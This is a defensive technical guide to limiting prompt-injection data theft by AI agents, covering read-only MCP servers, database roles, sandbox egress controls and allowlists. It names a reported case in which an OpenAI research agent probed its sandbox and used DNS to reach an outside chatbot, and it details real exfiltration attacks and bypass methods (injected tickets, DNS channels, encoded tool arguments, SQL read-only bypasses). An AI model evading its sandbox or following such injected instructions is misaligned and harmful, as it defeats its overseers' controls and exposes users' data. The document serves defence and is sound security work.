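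Meta allows an agent to have all three properties in one session if the job requires them and the agent is supervised, through human approval or some other reliable check. Human approval can be much weaker than it sounds. Willison reports an August 2026 Anthropic study in which 1,053 paid developers worked with a coding agent that asked permission for its commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 percent of the developers refused it. Anthropic was arguing for its own automatic approval system, which it says would have blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands. The result may not apply to someone who approves one outgoing email a day with the recipient and full text on screen. But an agent that depends on approval is no longer protected by its architecture, and Meta warns that users may confirm blindly.

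Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule because it covers changes of state, but objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe". He pointed out that one pair, untrustworthy input and the power to change things, can do harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property covers access to any sensitive system, so an agent without it can change only things that don't matter to its user's security. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

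Ayzenberg's answer makes the rule sounder but harder to apply, because a builder can't tell whether an agent has the second property by looking for confidential files. For example, an agent that can overwrite a public website's home page has access to a sensitive system, even though the site contains nothing secret.

### Three common jobs

An agent that summarises support tickets has to read text from strangers, and staff usually want that text combined with account records, so the outbound channel is the capability to remove.

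The choice is less clear for an agent that writes code in a private repository. Meta describes an internal coding agent that gives up untrusted content. A filter checks who wrote each piece of data before the agent sees it, and people review what the filter wrongly blocks. This could suit a large company that tracks authorship and needs its agents to change live systems. A small team whose project depends on hundreds of outside packages would do better to remove the agent's network access. The agent can still write code that sends data out when someone runs it later, so a person should review its changes before they run on a connected machine.

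An agent that researches the web alongside private notes doesn't need all three capabilities at the same time. Meta says that an agent can safely begin with web access and no private data, then make a one-way switch in which the harness disables communication before giving the agent access to internal systems. Hostile text from a web page stays in the conversation, but by then the agent has no way to send the notes out. The harness must not restore the connection in that session. It should also keep the notes read-only, or an injected instruction could be saved in them and reach a later session that has web access.

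The browser should be logged out during the web phase. OpenAI's Atlas has a logged-out mode, which Willison calls "very smart". The agent may still reveal parts of the user's question by sending them to search engines and websites.

| Job | Capability to remove | How to enforce it | What the user gives up | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising support tickets | Outbound channel | No web or posting tools, read-only account records, plain-text replies without images or clickable links | Automatic replies and online lookups | A hostile ticket distorts the summary |
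| Coding in a private repository | Outbound channel | No network during the session, packages installed beforehand, credentials for one repository and no live systems | Online documentation and new packages on demand | The agent writes harmful code that a reviewer misses |
| Researching the web alongside private notes | Private data while browsing, then the outbound channel | Logged-out browser first, then a one-way switch that cuts all connections before the notes open | Searches based on the notes, and further browsing after reading them | The question reveals private facts, or a hostile page distorts the answer |

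## Making a server read-only, and how read-only servers have failed

In July 2025 the security company General Analysis showed that one support ticket could make an agent leak private data from a database. Supabase, which provides databases to app developers, has an MCP server that lets an agent manage projects and run SQL queries. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes the attack. A customer files a ticket that contains instructions for the agent. When a developer later asks the agent in Cursor to list the latest tickets, the agent reads the instructions, looks up a private table of access tokens for other services, and adds the tokens to the ticket as a new message, which the customer can read.

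The agent could read that table because it used a database account that bypasses row-level security, the rules that decide which rows each user may see. The Supabase server alone supplied all three capabilities. The ticket was untrusted content, the token table was private data, and a reply to the ticket was a way to send data out.

In read-only mode, the agent can still read the ticket and the tokens, but it cannot post the reply because the database rejects the new message. Supabase's documentation already recommended this mode when the attack became public, though as protection against unintended changes. Willison urged the company to warn users much more explicitly about data theft.

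According to Supabase, read-only mode now runs the agent's SQL as a database user that can't write, and disables eleven other tools that can make changes. One of those tools deploys code to Supabase's servers, so an agent that still had it might publish the tokens through a small web program, even if it couldn't write to any table. The mode applies only if the address the agent uses to connect to the server includes the read-only setting, so a builder should check that it does.

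After the database refuses the write, the tokens are still in the conversation, and any other tool in the session that can send data, or an image in the reply window, can leak them. The agent can also still receive text written by strangers. Even if no table holds such text, the server can fetch a project's logs, which may record what outsiders put in their requests.

Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) describes prompt injection as the main concern even in read-only mode. The company had tried wrapping query results in warnings to the model and using classifiers for dangerous content. Both reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. At that point no customer had reported a leak through the server. Supabase's main advice is never to connect an agent to production data, which removes private data as well as the outbound channel.

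### Offering no write tools

A builder can limit a server at several layers, so that a mistake in one doesn't let the agent write. The outermost layer is the list of tools. GitHub (2026) documents a read-only option that limits its MCP server to tools that read. The option overrides every other setting, so a write tool stays off even if someone requests it by name in the configuration.

In Classmethod's *Use GitHub MCP in Read-only mode* (2026), the tester started the server in read-only mode and directly called the tool that creates a repository, although it no longer appeared in the tool list. The server returned a message that no such tool existed. This matters because an injected instruction can name a tool that the agent was never offered. The same refusal would have blocked the pull request that published private data in the GitHub attack Milanta and Beurer-Kellner demonstrated. About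 17 percent of users turn on read-only mode, according to the Model Context Protocol blog.

GitHub's read-only mode drops every tool whose readOnlyHint label isn't true, including tools with no label, so forgetting to label a write tool does no harm. But if a programmer mistakenly labels a write tool as read-only, the agent can still use it. Classmethod therefore recommends checking the version in use and combining the mode with a restricted credential.

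The label works in GitHub's server only because GitHub's own code checks it and blocks the call. When a server sends readOnlyHint to a client program, such as a code editor, the label is just the server author's statement about the tool and doesn't enforce anything. While MCP's designers were reviewing the labels, co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. They decided to call every label a hint.

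Clients mostly use the hints to decide when to ask for confirmation. A client may run a tool marked as read-only without asking, and show a dialog before it runs one marked as destructive. If a destructive tool is wrongly marked as read-only, the user may not get that warning. The labels are more useful inside a company that writes its own servers, where someone can check them against the code. The blog post distinguishes hints from contracts. If safety depends on a label being true, the limit should be enforced in the permissions or the program that runs the tool.

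### Credentials and database roles that cannot write

If the server's credential has no write permission, the service on the other end will refuse a change even when a write tool gets past the filter. On GitHub this means using a fine-grained token, which can give read access to chosen repositories. GitHub's older tokens use broader permissions. GitHub's manual lists the same "repo" permission for viewing a project's tags and for starting an automated workflow, so an older token with that permission allows both.

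A server can also use the credential to shorten its tool list. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, allows a server to show each caller only the tools that the caller's permissions cover. The agent then doesn't waste steps on calls the service would refuse.

Some services don't offer a narrow enough credential. A company that registers its own sign-in app for Supabase's server must give the app write access to every available category, although Supabase plans to add finer permissions. The read-only limit then depends on the server's tool filter and, for SQL, on the read-only database user.

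A database calls such a user a role, meaning an account with a particular set of rights. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026), a security bulletin from Amazon's cloud division, describes a minimal role as the strongest control, because the database enforces it regardless of what SQL arrives. (A CVE number identifies a publicly reported flaw.) For read-only use of PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, AWS recommends giving the role three rights:

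- connecting to the database
- using the schemas the agent needs, which are named groups of tables
- reading the tables in those schemas with SELECT, the SQL command for reading

The role should never be a superuser or the master account, because those accounts bypass row-level security, can read stored credentials and can end other users' sessions. AWS also advises making the role's transactions read-only. PostgreSQL has a setting for this, but a session can switch it off, so it is only a backup to withholding write privileges.

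Giving a server's database role only SELECT rights is sound advice, but in PostgreSQL such a role can still write in some cases. *MCP Servers for SQL* (Vivek, 2026), by the founder of the database dashboard company Draxlr, slightly overstates the protection when it says the role can't write no matter what SQL reaches it. By default, every PostgreSQL role can run functions that other users create, and a function's creator can make it run with the creator's own rights. A SELECT that calls such a function can therefore write. Before version 15, every role could also create tables in the default schema, and an upgraded database may keep that permission. A builder should make sure the agent's role has neither permission.

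When a server handles several customers, a role that can't write may still be able to read every customer's rows. Vivek recommends taking the customer's identity from the login and never from a tool argument, which the model fills in and an attacker could influence. The server then passes the identity to the database's row-level security as a setting that lasts for one transaction. If the setting lasts longer and the server reuses the connection for another customer, that customer may see the previous one's data.

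### One statement per call, and no connections from the database host

A transaction is a group of statements that the database handles as a unit. In a read-only transaction, PostgreSQL refuses statements that would change permanent tables, even if the role has the right to change them. This guards against mistakes in the role's permissions, such as write access that someone granted for a single job and forgot to revoke. It also stops the function that runs with its author's rights from writing to those tables.

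The MCP server has to open the transaction itself and accept one statement per call. Otherwise the agent can send one statement that ends the transaction and another that writes. A prepared statement enforces the one-statement limit more reliably than counting semicolons, which can also appear inside ordinary text. The server asks the database to prepare the query before running it, and PostgreSQL rejects anything that contains more than one statement.

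A read-only transaction stops less than a builder might expect. In PostgreSQL, a query can still read files on the database's machine if its role has that right, and a sufficiently powerful role can start programs there. Extensions such as dblink let a query connect to another database. Each of these actions can expose data or send it somewhere without changing a table.

Such a connection starts from the database's machine, so cutting off the agent's network access doesn't block it. The innermost layer is therefore a firewall rule on the database host. The rule accepts queries from the MCP server and blocks connections that the host opens itself, except those it needs for jobs such as backups. Customers of a hosted database may not control its firewall, but they can check which extensions are installed (Supabase's server has a tool for this) and remove those that open connections.

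The firewall can't replace the layers above it. In the Supabase attack, the agent wrote the tokens into a ticket and the customer read them through the company's own app, so the database never had to contact an outside address.

### Several statements in one call

Anthropic published a reference MCP server for PostgreSQL that opened a read-only transaction and then ran whatever SQL the agent sent. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* shows that input could end the transaction and then delete every table, because the software connecting the server to the database accepted several statements in one string. Datadog published the study on 21 August 2025, although Vivek's guide dates it to April 2026.

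A researcher first reported the flaw in November 2024, eight days after the server's release. Datadog found it independently and sent Anthropic a patch on 1 April 2025. Zed Industries fixed its own version of the server eight days later. Anthropic corrected its source code on 29 May and archived the project the same day, without releasing a corrected package. When Datadog's study appeared, people were still downloading the vulnerable package about 21,000 times a week.

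A minimal role would have prevented the deletion but not all of the harm. The server kept database connections open and reused them, so a change to one connection's settings could affect later calls. Datadog's example sets a one-millisecond time limit on queries, so any slower query later run on that connection fails, even if it comes from another user. The patch uses a prepared statement and closes the connection after every call.

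ProxySQL, a program that passes queries between applications and their databases, had a similar flaw in a tool called run_sql_readonly. Sawicki, in *CVE-2026-48774*, traces it to a check that treated the SQL as plain text, rejecting anything that contained certain forbidden words and accepting the rest if it began with an allowed word such as SELECT. ProxySQL then sent the whole text over a connection that allowed several statements. A harmless read followed by a command to rename a table passed the check because renaming wasn't on the forbidden list.

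The tool returned only the result of the read, so a person reviewing the agent's log would have seen a successful query. Sawicki had to inspect the database to confirm that the table had been renamed. The next call returned an error about commands being out of sync, which is a useful warning sign in a log. Sawicki reproduced the flaw in versions 4.0.6 to 4.0.8, but the *CVE-2026-48774* entry in OSV, a public database of flaws, lists versions 3.0.0 to 3.0.8. Users of either series should check that they have a fixed release.

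Checking only the start of a query is a recurring mistake. OSV's *CVE-2025-59333* describes an earlier server that tested whether the text began with SELECT and then passed all of it to the database. Researchers at the security company Akamai found a variant in the server for Apache Doris, a database for analysing large amounts of data. That server placed a database name in front of the query but checked only the query, so an attacker could put SQL in the name. The check also covered only the first part of the combined text.

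Akamai examined about 300 official MCP servers with an automated tool and reported flaws in three projects. One of them, Alibaba's server for managed databases, included a search tool that returned descriptions of tables to anyone who could connect, without requiring a login. Alibaba decided not to change it. An attacker can steal from a server like this without tricking an agent, and making it read-only would not help.

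### Incomplete lists of forbidden commands

Some servers try to recognise dangerous SQL and refuse it before it reaches the database. The programmer has to think of every command that can change something and every way to write it. In September 2026, AWS published three bulletins about servers where such checks had failed.

CVE-2026-85787 let crafted SQL change data through AWS's PostgreSQL server even though the user had set it to read-only. According to HOL's *CVE-2026-85787*, one of the omissions was a function that changes database settings from inside an ordinary query. A list of forbidden commands can easily miss such a function because the statement around it is a normal SELECT.

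AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) reports a more serious flaw in the same server. In the default read-only mode, a crafted statement could run operating system commands on the database's machine. This worked only on customer-managed databases, and only if the server's role was a superuser or had a specific right to run programs. A minimal role would have stopped the attack. Even if the role was too powerful, a firewall on that machine would have limited where the commands could send data.

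In AWS's server for the MySQL database, comments inside the SQL could hide a forbidden statement from the read-only check. AWS's *CVE-2026-85788* (2026) calls the server's read-only mode "a best-effort safeguard" and identifies the MySQL user's permissions as the effective boundary. It advises against giving that user the FILE privilege, which allows a query to read or write files on the database's machine. A product's "read-only" setting may therefore be a filter that its own vendor doesn't treat as a security boundary.

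The problem extends beyond AWS. According to Vivek, the penetration tester Maximilian Hildebrand published a series in July 2026 that reported read-only bypasses in 14 SQL servers, including the official one for MariaDB. Some had incomplete lists of forbidden commands, with omissions such as SET, which can change a database user's password. Others accepted several statements at once, or a statement that hid a write after a WITH clause, which normally names an intermediate result. A third group pasted tool arguments directly into SQL text. This mistake can affect even a server that doesn't accept SQL from the agent, because an argument such as a customer's name can contain SQL. Vivek adds that in at least one case, an attacker could chain these flaws on PostgreSQL to run code on the database's machine.

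### Functions inside a valid query

A server can also list what it permits and refuse everything else. Postgres MCP Pro, an open-source server for PostgreSQL, did this in its restricted mode. It ran each query in a read-only transaction. It also parsed the query into its grammatical parts and compared the functions in it with a list of permitted ones. This is much better than searching for forbidden words, but the check covered only some of the places where a function can appear.

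VulnCheck's *Postgres MCP Pro 0.3.0 Restricted-Mode Bypass via FROM-Clause Function* describes how an attacker could call functions that read files on the database's machine. A query's FROM clause normally names the table to read, but PostgreSQL also accepts a function there. The parser classified such a function as a different kind of element, which the server allowed without checking the function's name.

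OSV's *CVE-2026-85620* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 9.2 out of 10, although the rating includes no damage to data integrity. The query was read-only, but it read things nobody had meant to share, possibly including passwords and encryption keys stored in files. AI2SQL's *Your "Read-Only" Database MCP Probably Isn't* argues that many checks test whether a statement writes, when the danger often lies in the functions it calls. A read-only transaction has the same limitation, because reading a file doesn't change a table.

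A minimal role would have blocked the file access, since PostgreSQL reserves those functions for superusers and roles granted the right to use them. A role's restrictions can also apply when a query reaches a function indirectly. Redpanda, which sells a platform for connecting agents to data, blocks certain locking functions by name in its SQL server. It warns in its documentation that a connection can still reach one indirectly, and recommends a database user with only read rights.

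The table lists the servers whose flaws allowed writes or unintended reads, and the versions to look for. It assumes a role that can read the necessary tables but has no rights over files, programs or other users' functions.

| Server | What got past the check | Affected versions | Fix | Would a minimal role have contained it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's reference PostgreSQL server | Several statements | Published package, including 0.6.2 | Zed Industries' version, from 0.1.4 | Changes to data, yes; changes to connection settings, no |
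| ProxySQL | Several statements | 4.0.6 to 4.0.8 by Sawicki's tests | 4.0.9 | Changes to tables, yes; changes to connection settings, no |
| Apache Doris | SQL in the database name | 0.6 and earlier | Patch issued in December 2025 | Changes to data, yes |
| AWS PostgreSQL server | Commands missing from the forbidden list | Before 1.1.7 | 1.1.7 | Changes to data and operating system commands, yes |
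| AWS MySQL server | Statements hidden by comments | 1.0.21 and earlier | 1.0.23 | Changes to data, yes |
| Postgres MCP Pro | A function in the FROM clause | 0.3.0 and earlier | No release by 5 September 2026 | File access, yes |

The entry for Postgres MCP Pro is based on *Postgres MCP Pro Restricted-Mode Bypass Exposes the Gap in AI Database Security* (Callahan, 2026), which reported that a fix was awaiting review on that date. Anyone who still uses the server should look for a later release, and should restrict the server's database role whether or not they find one.

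A builder can avoid most of these flaws by not accepting SQL from the agent. The server could instead offer a tool that takes a customer number and runs one fixed query, passing the number to the database separately from the SQL, which is the usual fix for SQL injection. This is enough for a support agent that always looks up the same four facts, but Datadog notes that agents often need more open-ended tools. An analyst's agent probably needs them, so its server has to rely mainly on the database role's permissions to block writes.

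### Why a read-only tool can still send

A server can pass every test for writes and still give the agent an outbound channel, because the service receives whatever the model puts in a request's arguments. The current MCP specification gives the example of a weather tool that accepts a city name or zip code as text. Such a tool changes nothing, so readOnlyHint would be true. But unless the server checks the location, a model under an attacker's influence could enter a client's bank details in that field, and whoever runs the weather service would receive them.

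MCP's labels allow a tool to be both read-only and open-world. StackOne, which sells connectors to other companies' software, marks a tool as read-only if it only reads or searches, and marks all its tools as open-world because they call outside services. A client that skips confirmation for read-only tools would let the agent send text to those services without asking the user. The MCP blog suggests blocking open-world tools once a session has accessed private data. This policy is useful if the company has checked the labels, but according to the post, any guarantee against exfiltration has to come from network controls or sandboxing.

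GitHub's hosted server has a tool for searching its support documentation. The tool's description includes an instruction for the model to pass on the user's latest message unedited. If that message contained a password, the search would send the password to GitHub. A company that already stores its code with GitHub may accept this exposure, since GitHub isn't the attacker. But if a stranger ran a server with the same design, the stranger would receive every message that triggered a search.

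The inventory may also need to list machines between the agent and the service as observers. The MCP specification lets servers mark arguments that clients should copy into the headers of a web request, where those machines can read them. It warns server developers not to mark passwords or personal data this way.

The specification also recommends that clients show a tool's inputs to the user before the call, partly to prevent exfiltration. A person may notice a bank account number in a weather request, but is less likely to notice a secret the model has encoded as ordinary-looking input. Suppose the weather server accepts only names from a fixed list of $n$ cities. Each call can still carry up to $\log_2 n$ bits, so $k$ calls can carry up to $k \log_2 n$ bits. With 256 cities, one call can carry 8 bits, enough for one character of a password, and 16 plausible weather requests could spell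 out a 16-character password.

A short list of permitted values and a cap on the number of calls slow theft and limit how much data can leave, but they don't remove the channel. To remove it, the builder has to run the weather lookup in a session with no private data, serve the forecasts from a copy inside the company's network, or leave the tool out.

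## Cutting the network: sandboxes with no route out, and lists of permitted destinations

A shell tool can start any program on the agent's machine, including programs that send data, so removing the agent's other sending tools doesn't close the outbound channel. The builder also has to limit what those programs can reach. A sandbox is an environment in which the operating system restricts what a program may do, and egress control is the part that limits which connections may leave. The operating system enforces this limit on the running program, so it applies no matter what command the model writes.

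### No route out, or one route through a proxy

The strictest sandbox has no network connection. On Linux, a builder can start a command in its own network namespace, a private set of network interfaces, and leave that namespace unconnected so the command can't reach another machine. This suits a job that has all its files at the start, such as editing code and running its tests.

Other jobs need a few connections. The usual design keeps the sandbox cut off and gives it one path to a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that makes connections for it and refuses any destination that isn't on an allowlist. Anthropic documents this design for Claude Code, its coding agent. When the user has turned the sandbox on, a connection goes through these steps:

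1. The model requests a command, and Claude Code starts it inside the sandbox. On Linux the command gets an unconnected namespace. On macOS the operating system by default blocks every connection except the one to the proxy.
2. Claude Code sets environment variables that tell programs to use the proxy.
3. A program asks the proxy for a host, such as a package registry, and the proxy compares the name with its lists. The list of allowed hosts starts empty.
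4. If the name is allowed, the proxy looks up its address and connects. It refuses names that lead only to the user's own machine or to a cloud provider's metadata address.

A program that ignores the variables in step 2 can't connect even to an allowed host, because it has no other route. Most database drivers ignore them and so fail in the sandbox. This inconveniences developers, but if the sandbox only set the variables, it would restrict just the programs that follow them, and a malicious program could get out by ignoring them.

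The limits also apply to any process the command starts. Otherwise, an agent could run a harmless-looking test script that launches a second program to upload files. The limits would also block the malicious package in Willison's example from uploading every file it can reach, unless it could send them to an allowed host.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs without network access by default. In the cloud version, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, setup scripts first install what the project needs, with access to the internet and any secrets the user has configured. OpenAI then removes the secrets and starts the agent offline. This protects the secrets if the model later reads hostile text, but a malicious package installed during setup could still steal them without involving the model.

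On a user's own computer, Codex has one setting for network access and another for the proxy that enforces the allowlist. The proxy is off by default. If a user turns on network access but not the proxy, commands can connect to any destination.

### What stays outside the sandbox

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands. The tools that fetch web pages and search the web run outside it, as do local MCP servers and hooks (commands that Claude Code runs automatically at certain moments). The sandbox's list of allowed hosts doesn't limit the web-fetching tool. In the inventory, these tools keep whatever outbound channels they had. To put everything behind one boundary, the builder has to run all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine with its own network limit. Claude Code then has to contact the model's provider from inside that boundary, so the provider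 goes on the allowlist.

Several defaults also let a command leave the sandbox or reach a new host. A builder who wants a deterministic control should check four settings:

- **failIfUnavailable** makes Claude Code exit if the sandbox can't start. Otherwise it runs commands without one.
- **allowUnsandboxedCommands**, set to false, stops the model from retrying a blocked command outside the sandbox.
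- **strictAllowlist** refuses unlisted hosts. Otherwise the decision may fall to the user or to a classifier model, and in the mode that bypasses permissions, Claude Code allows the connection.
- **excludedCommands** lists commands that run outside the sandbox with the user's full access, so it should be empty or very short.

A sandbox on the user's machine can't restrict an agent that runs on its vendor's servers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when connected to Gmail. The request carrying the data left from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's company might have found no trace of it in its own network logs. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025. Customers of hosted agents depend on the vendor's egress control and can use only the settings the vendor offers.

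### Why limits on files and on the network need each other

Network limits protect files that the agent can read. By default, sandboxed commands in Claude Code can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold credentials. If data can leak through even one allowed host, all of those files are at risk. Users can block access to chosen files or replace a credential with a placeholder. With a placeholder, the proxy inserts the real value only in requests to hosts the user has named, so a command that tries to print or upload the credential has only the placeholder.

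Blocking a sandbox's network access also requires limiting which files its commands can edit. A command with no network access could still add a line to the user's shell startup file that uploads a folder. The next time the user opened a terminal, that line would run outside the sandbox with full network access. The same attack works with any file that a program outside the sandbox later executes or reads as settings.

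Claude Code therefore blocks writes to its own settings, to several startup files and to the scripts that the version-control program Git runs automatically, even in folders where it can otherwise write. Users can't exempt these files individually, but they can switch off all file limits and keep the network limit. Anthropic advises this only when users are confident the work won't widen its own access.

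Local sockets, which connect programs on the same machine, can also bypass the network limit. The socket that controls Docker, a program for running containers, effectively gives a command access to the whole host, so allowing it defeats the sandbox even if no outside addresses are permitted.

### Name lookups

Many firewalls that block everything else still allow Domain Name System (DNS) lookups, which turn a site's name into a numerical address. A program sends the name to a resolver. If the resolver doesn't already have the answer, it forwards the lookup to a name server chosen by the domain's owner. An attacker who owns a domain can therefore read data that the agent puts into a name under that domain, even though the agent's machine never connects to the attacker's.

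Haryati and Zychlinski (2026), in *Model-as-a-Trojan*, tested a container whose gateway dropped all traffic except name lookups. Web connections failed, even to sites whose names the container could look up. The researchers still recovered a planted secret from the lookups in five of six trials. In a related test, two lookups carried 156 bytes, more than most passwords need. They then switched to a resolver that answered only for names on an allowlist. The model made the same attempt, but the resolver refused the lookups and forwarded none of the secret. It also logged the refused names, which a monitoring program could have used to raise an alarm. The model leaked without reading any hostile text because the researchers had tampered with its weights, so cutting the network also limits a model altered in this way.

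The same paper describes three real cases. Check Point Research found a DNS channel out of ChatGPT's code-running environment, which OpenAI had documented as unable to make outbound requests. Unit 42, a security research group, used DNS to escape a code sandbox that Amazon's cloud division advertised as having no external network access. In the third case, which involved no attacker, an OpenAI research agent in training tested its sandbox's network controls, found that the DNS resolver still worked and used it to consult an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused tool-use training for its most capable models and then restricted DNS lookups to an allowlist.

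A sandbox whose only route out is a proxy avoids this problem if the proxy does the lookups. In Claude Code, a sandboxed command can't send a lookup itself, and the proxy looks up a name only after finding it on the allowlist, so an invented name under the attacker's domain never reaches a resolver. Someone who builds a container by hand must separately remove the resolver or restrict it to an allowlist.

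A permitted domain can also expose private data from the company's network to the agent. In an attack called DNS rebinding, the domain's owner gives its public address when the proxy checks the name and an internal address when the program connects. OpenAI says that Codex's checks reduce this risk but don't eliminate it, because that would require connecting to the same address the proxy had checked. Where hostile name servers are a concern, OpenAI recommends another egress control at a lower layer.

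### Prompt-level and network-level defences on the same attack

In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) compared both kinds of defence in an experiment at eBay. They built an agent on Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, and put a secret directly in the model's input. They then asked the agent to summarise a web page that contained a hidden instruction to send the secret to the researchers' server.

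The researchers tested every combination of four hiding places, two ways of reaching the page (directly or through redirects) and two ways of sending the secret (whole or in four pieces), with 30 runs for each of the 16 combinations. Data reached their server in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88 percent (the abstract gives a probability of about 0.89), and in none of the 120 runs with harmless pages. In 95 percent of the successful attacks, the agent's final answer looked normal, so checking that answer would have missed the theft.

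Splitting the secret across requests made it harder to spot. The first request contained recognisable sensitive data in 97 percent of the runs that sent the secret whole and 26 percent of those that split it, though split attacks also failed more often. These figures are rough, because the paper gives a lower rate for the first three requests together than for the first one alone, which is impossible under its own definition.

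The researchers then chose a version of the attack that had always succeeded and added one defence at a time, with 30 runs for each.

| Defence | Where it acts | Model tried to send | Data got out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction to ignore commands in web content | Prompt | 67% | 67% |
| Tags marking web content as untrusted | Prompt | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction and tags together | Prompt | 57% | 57% |
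| Allowlist of domains | Network | 100% | 0% |
| Blocklist of suspicious addresses | Network | 83% | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" | Content of the request | 23% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking text | Content of the request | 0% | 0% |

The allowlist gives the clearest result because the model tried to send the secret every time and nothing got out. The other zero-leak results are weaker evidence. The blocklist rejected addresses containing words such as "collect", which appears in the paper's example attack, but a real attacker would change the word. The filter for random-looking text had nothing to block because the model stopped trying. The researchers suggest that the model avoided such text while the filter was active, but the filter checks requests after the model has written them, so it is unclear why it would change what the model attempts.

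We can't tell from one small model how often a current product would leak. The researchers deliberately favoured the attacker by using a minimal system prompt and putting the secret in plain view. In the test that Anthropic commissioned, much stronger models withstood all 720 attempts. Lan and colleagues argue that more capable models might follow injected instructions more reliably, but they didn't test any.

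A weak model is still well suited to testing the allowlist, because the code that compares the destination with the list doesn't use the model. But the researchers chose a destination that was plainly off the list, and they didn't test DNS. In several real attacks, the data went to or through a destination on the list.

### How permitted destinations leak

**A permitted destination can leak data if the attacker has an account there.** Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, ran its commands in a virtual machine that could reach very few domains. One of them was Anthropic's API, the interface through which programs use its models. In January 2026, two days after the product's release, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed how to steal a file through it. The user gave the agent a document containing hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. The agent used that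 key to upload one of the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The file included parts of people's Social Security numbers, and nobody had to approve the upload.

PromptArmor demonstrated this with Claude Haiku, a smaller model, and used the same upload method against Opus 4.5 in another test. Johann Rehberger had already reported the flaw in Anthropic's chat product, and Anthropic had acknowledged it but not fixed it. Anthropic began updating the virtual machine after the Cowork demonstration, according to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*.

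A domain name identifies a service but not whose account a request uses. To check the account, the proxy has to decrypt the request. It could then replace any key the agent supplies with the company's own, so that an upload would stay in the company's account.

OpenAI (2026) published the network policy it uses for Codex within the company. The policy blocks a site where anyone can post text, requires approval for unfamiliar domains, and automatically allows only a Microsoft login site and OpenAI's own subdomains. Keeping the list short is good practice, but outsiders also have OpenAI accounts, so a company copying the policy should check what an agent could upload to those subdomains using an outsider's key.

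Google's Antigravity came with a default allowlist for its browser tool that included webhook.site, a site for testing software where anyone can create an address and read every request sent to it. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes how the attack that took cloud keys through a shell command used this site. The agent put the keys and some code into a webhook.site address and opened it in the browser. A builder should read a default list before accepting it, since whoever wrote it may have chosen entries for convenience.

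The list also covered only the browser, and PromptArmor found three other ways to get data out without the browser tools. In June 2026, *Faking the Pipeline* (Odson and Morris, 2026) demonstrated another leak that relied on Antigravity's chat window displaying images.

A list of permitted destinations can fail if one of them forwards requests elsewhere. In the EchoLeak attack, an email to a user of Microsoft 365 Copilot contained hidden instructions that led the assistant to put private data into an image address. Microsoft's Content Security Policy, which limits the sites a page may load content from, didn't include the attacker's site. But it allowed every address under the domain of Teams, Microsoft's chat service, and one of those addresses could forward a request to any site. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10.

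Accounts of that address differ. Willison (2025) calls it an open redirect, which tells the browser to go to another site. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of the attack, describes a preview service that fetched the attacker's address itself. A proxy that checks every request can refuse the second request that the agent's side makes after a redirect. But when the permitted service fetches the address itself, the second request starts on that service's machines and never reaches the proxy, so the only protection is to leave such services off the list.

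A permitted domain can change hands, as happened in ForcedLeak, a vulnerability in Salesforce's platform for business agents, Agentforce. An attacker put hidden instructions in the description field of a public contact form, which had room for 42,000 characters, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*. When an employee later asked the agent about that contact, the instructions made it put customers' email addresses into an image URL. Salesforce's policy allowed images from a once-trustworthy domain whose registration had expired. Researchers at Noma Security bought the domain and received the data.

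The Hacker News (2025) reported that Salesforce recovered the domain and began checking the links its agents produce against a list of trusted addresses. The original list was presumably sound when someone wrote it, so each entry needs an owner who periodically checks that the domain still belongs to the same organisation.

### Limits on request methods

A builder can restrict the kinds of request an agent makes as well as the domains it can reach. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes an option in Codex's cloud version that permits only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, the methods programs normally use to fetch pages or ask about them. The option blocks POST, PUT and other methods that programs use to upload or change things.

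Such a rule would probably have stopped the Cowork theft, which uploaded a whole file. It wouldn't have stopped the Antigravity, EchoLeak or ForcedLeak attacks, because all three put data in the address of a GET request. Willison describes a similar flaw in Superhuman, an email app, which allowed images from Google's document site. Google Forms runs on the same site and can save data that arrives in a GET request, so the attacker could collect the data there. Restricting methods limits the data each request can carry and prevents some changes on other people's systems, but leaves the agent with an outbound channel.

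The rule also requires a proxy that can read the request's method, which is encrypted in an ordinary secure web request. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Network Proxy*, explains that the local version of Codex therefore disables SOCKS5 proxy connections when the user selects read-only network access.

Encryption causes a related problem for domain lists. Claude Code's proxy normally allows or blocks a connection based on the host name that a program supplies, and doesn't decrypt the traffic that follows. If a hosting company serves many sites from the same machines, a program can name a permitted site to the proxy and a different one inside the encrypted request. Anthropic warns of this technique, called domain fronting, and recommends that anyone who needs a stronger guarantee use a custom proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic.

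### A test for each entry

All four cases would have failed the same test, which is that no outsider can read anything the agent sends to the destination. As with the rows of the inventory, a single failure gives the agent an outbound channel, so long lists are risky. If each entry independently had a 1 percent chance of failing, a list of 71 would have about a 51 percent chance ($1-0.99^{71}$) of containing at least one failure.

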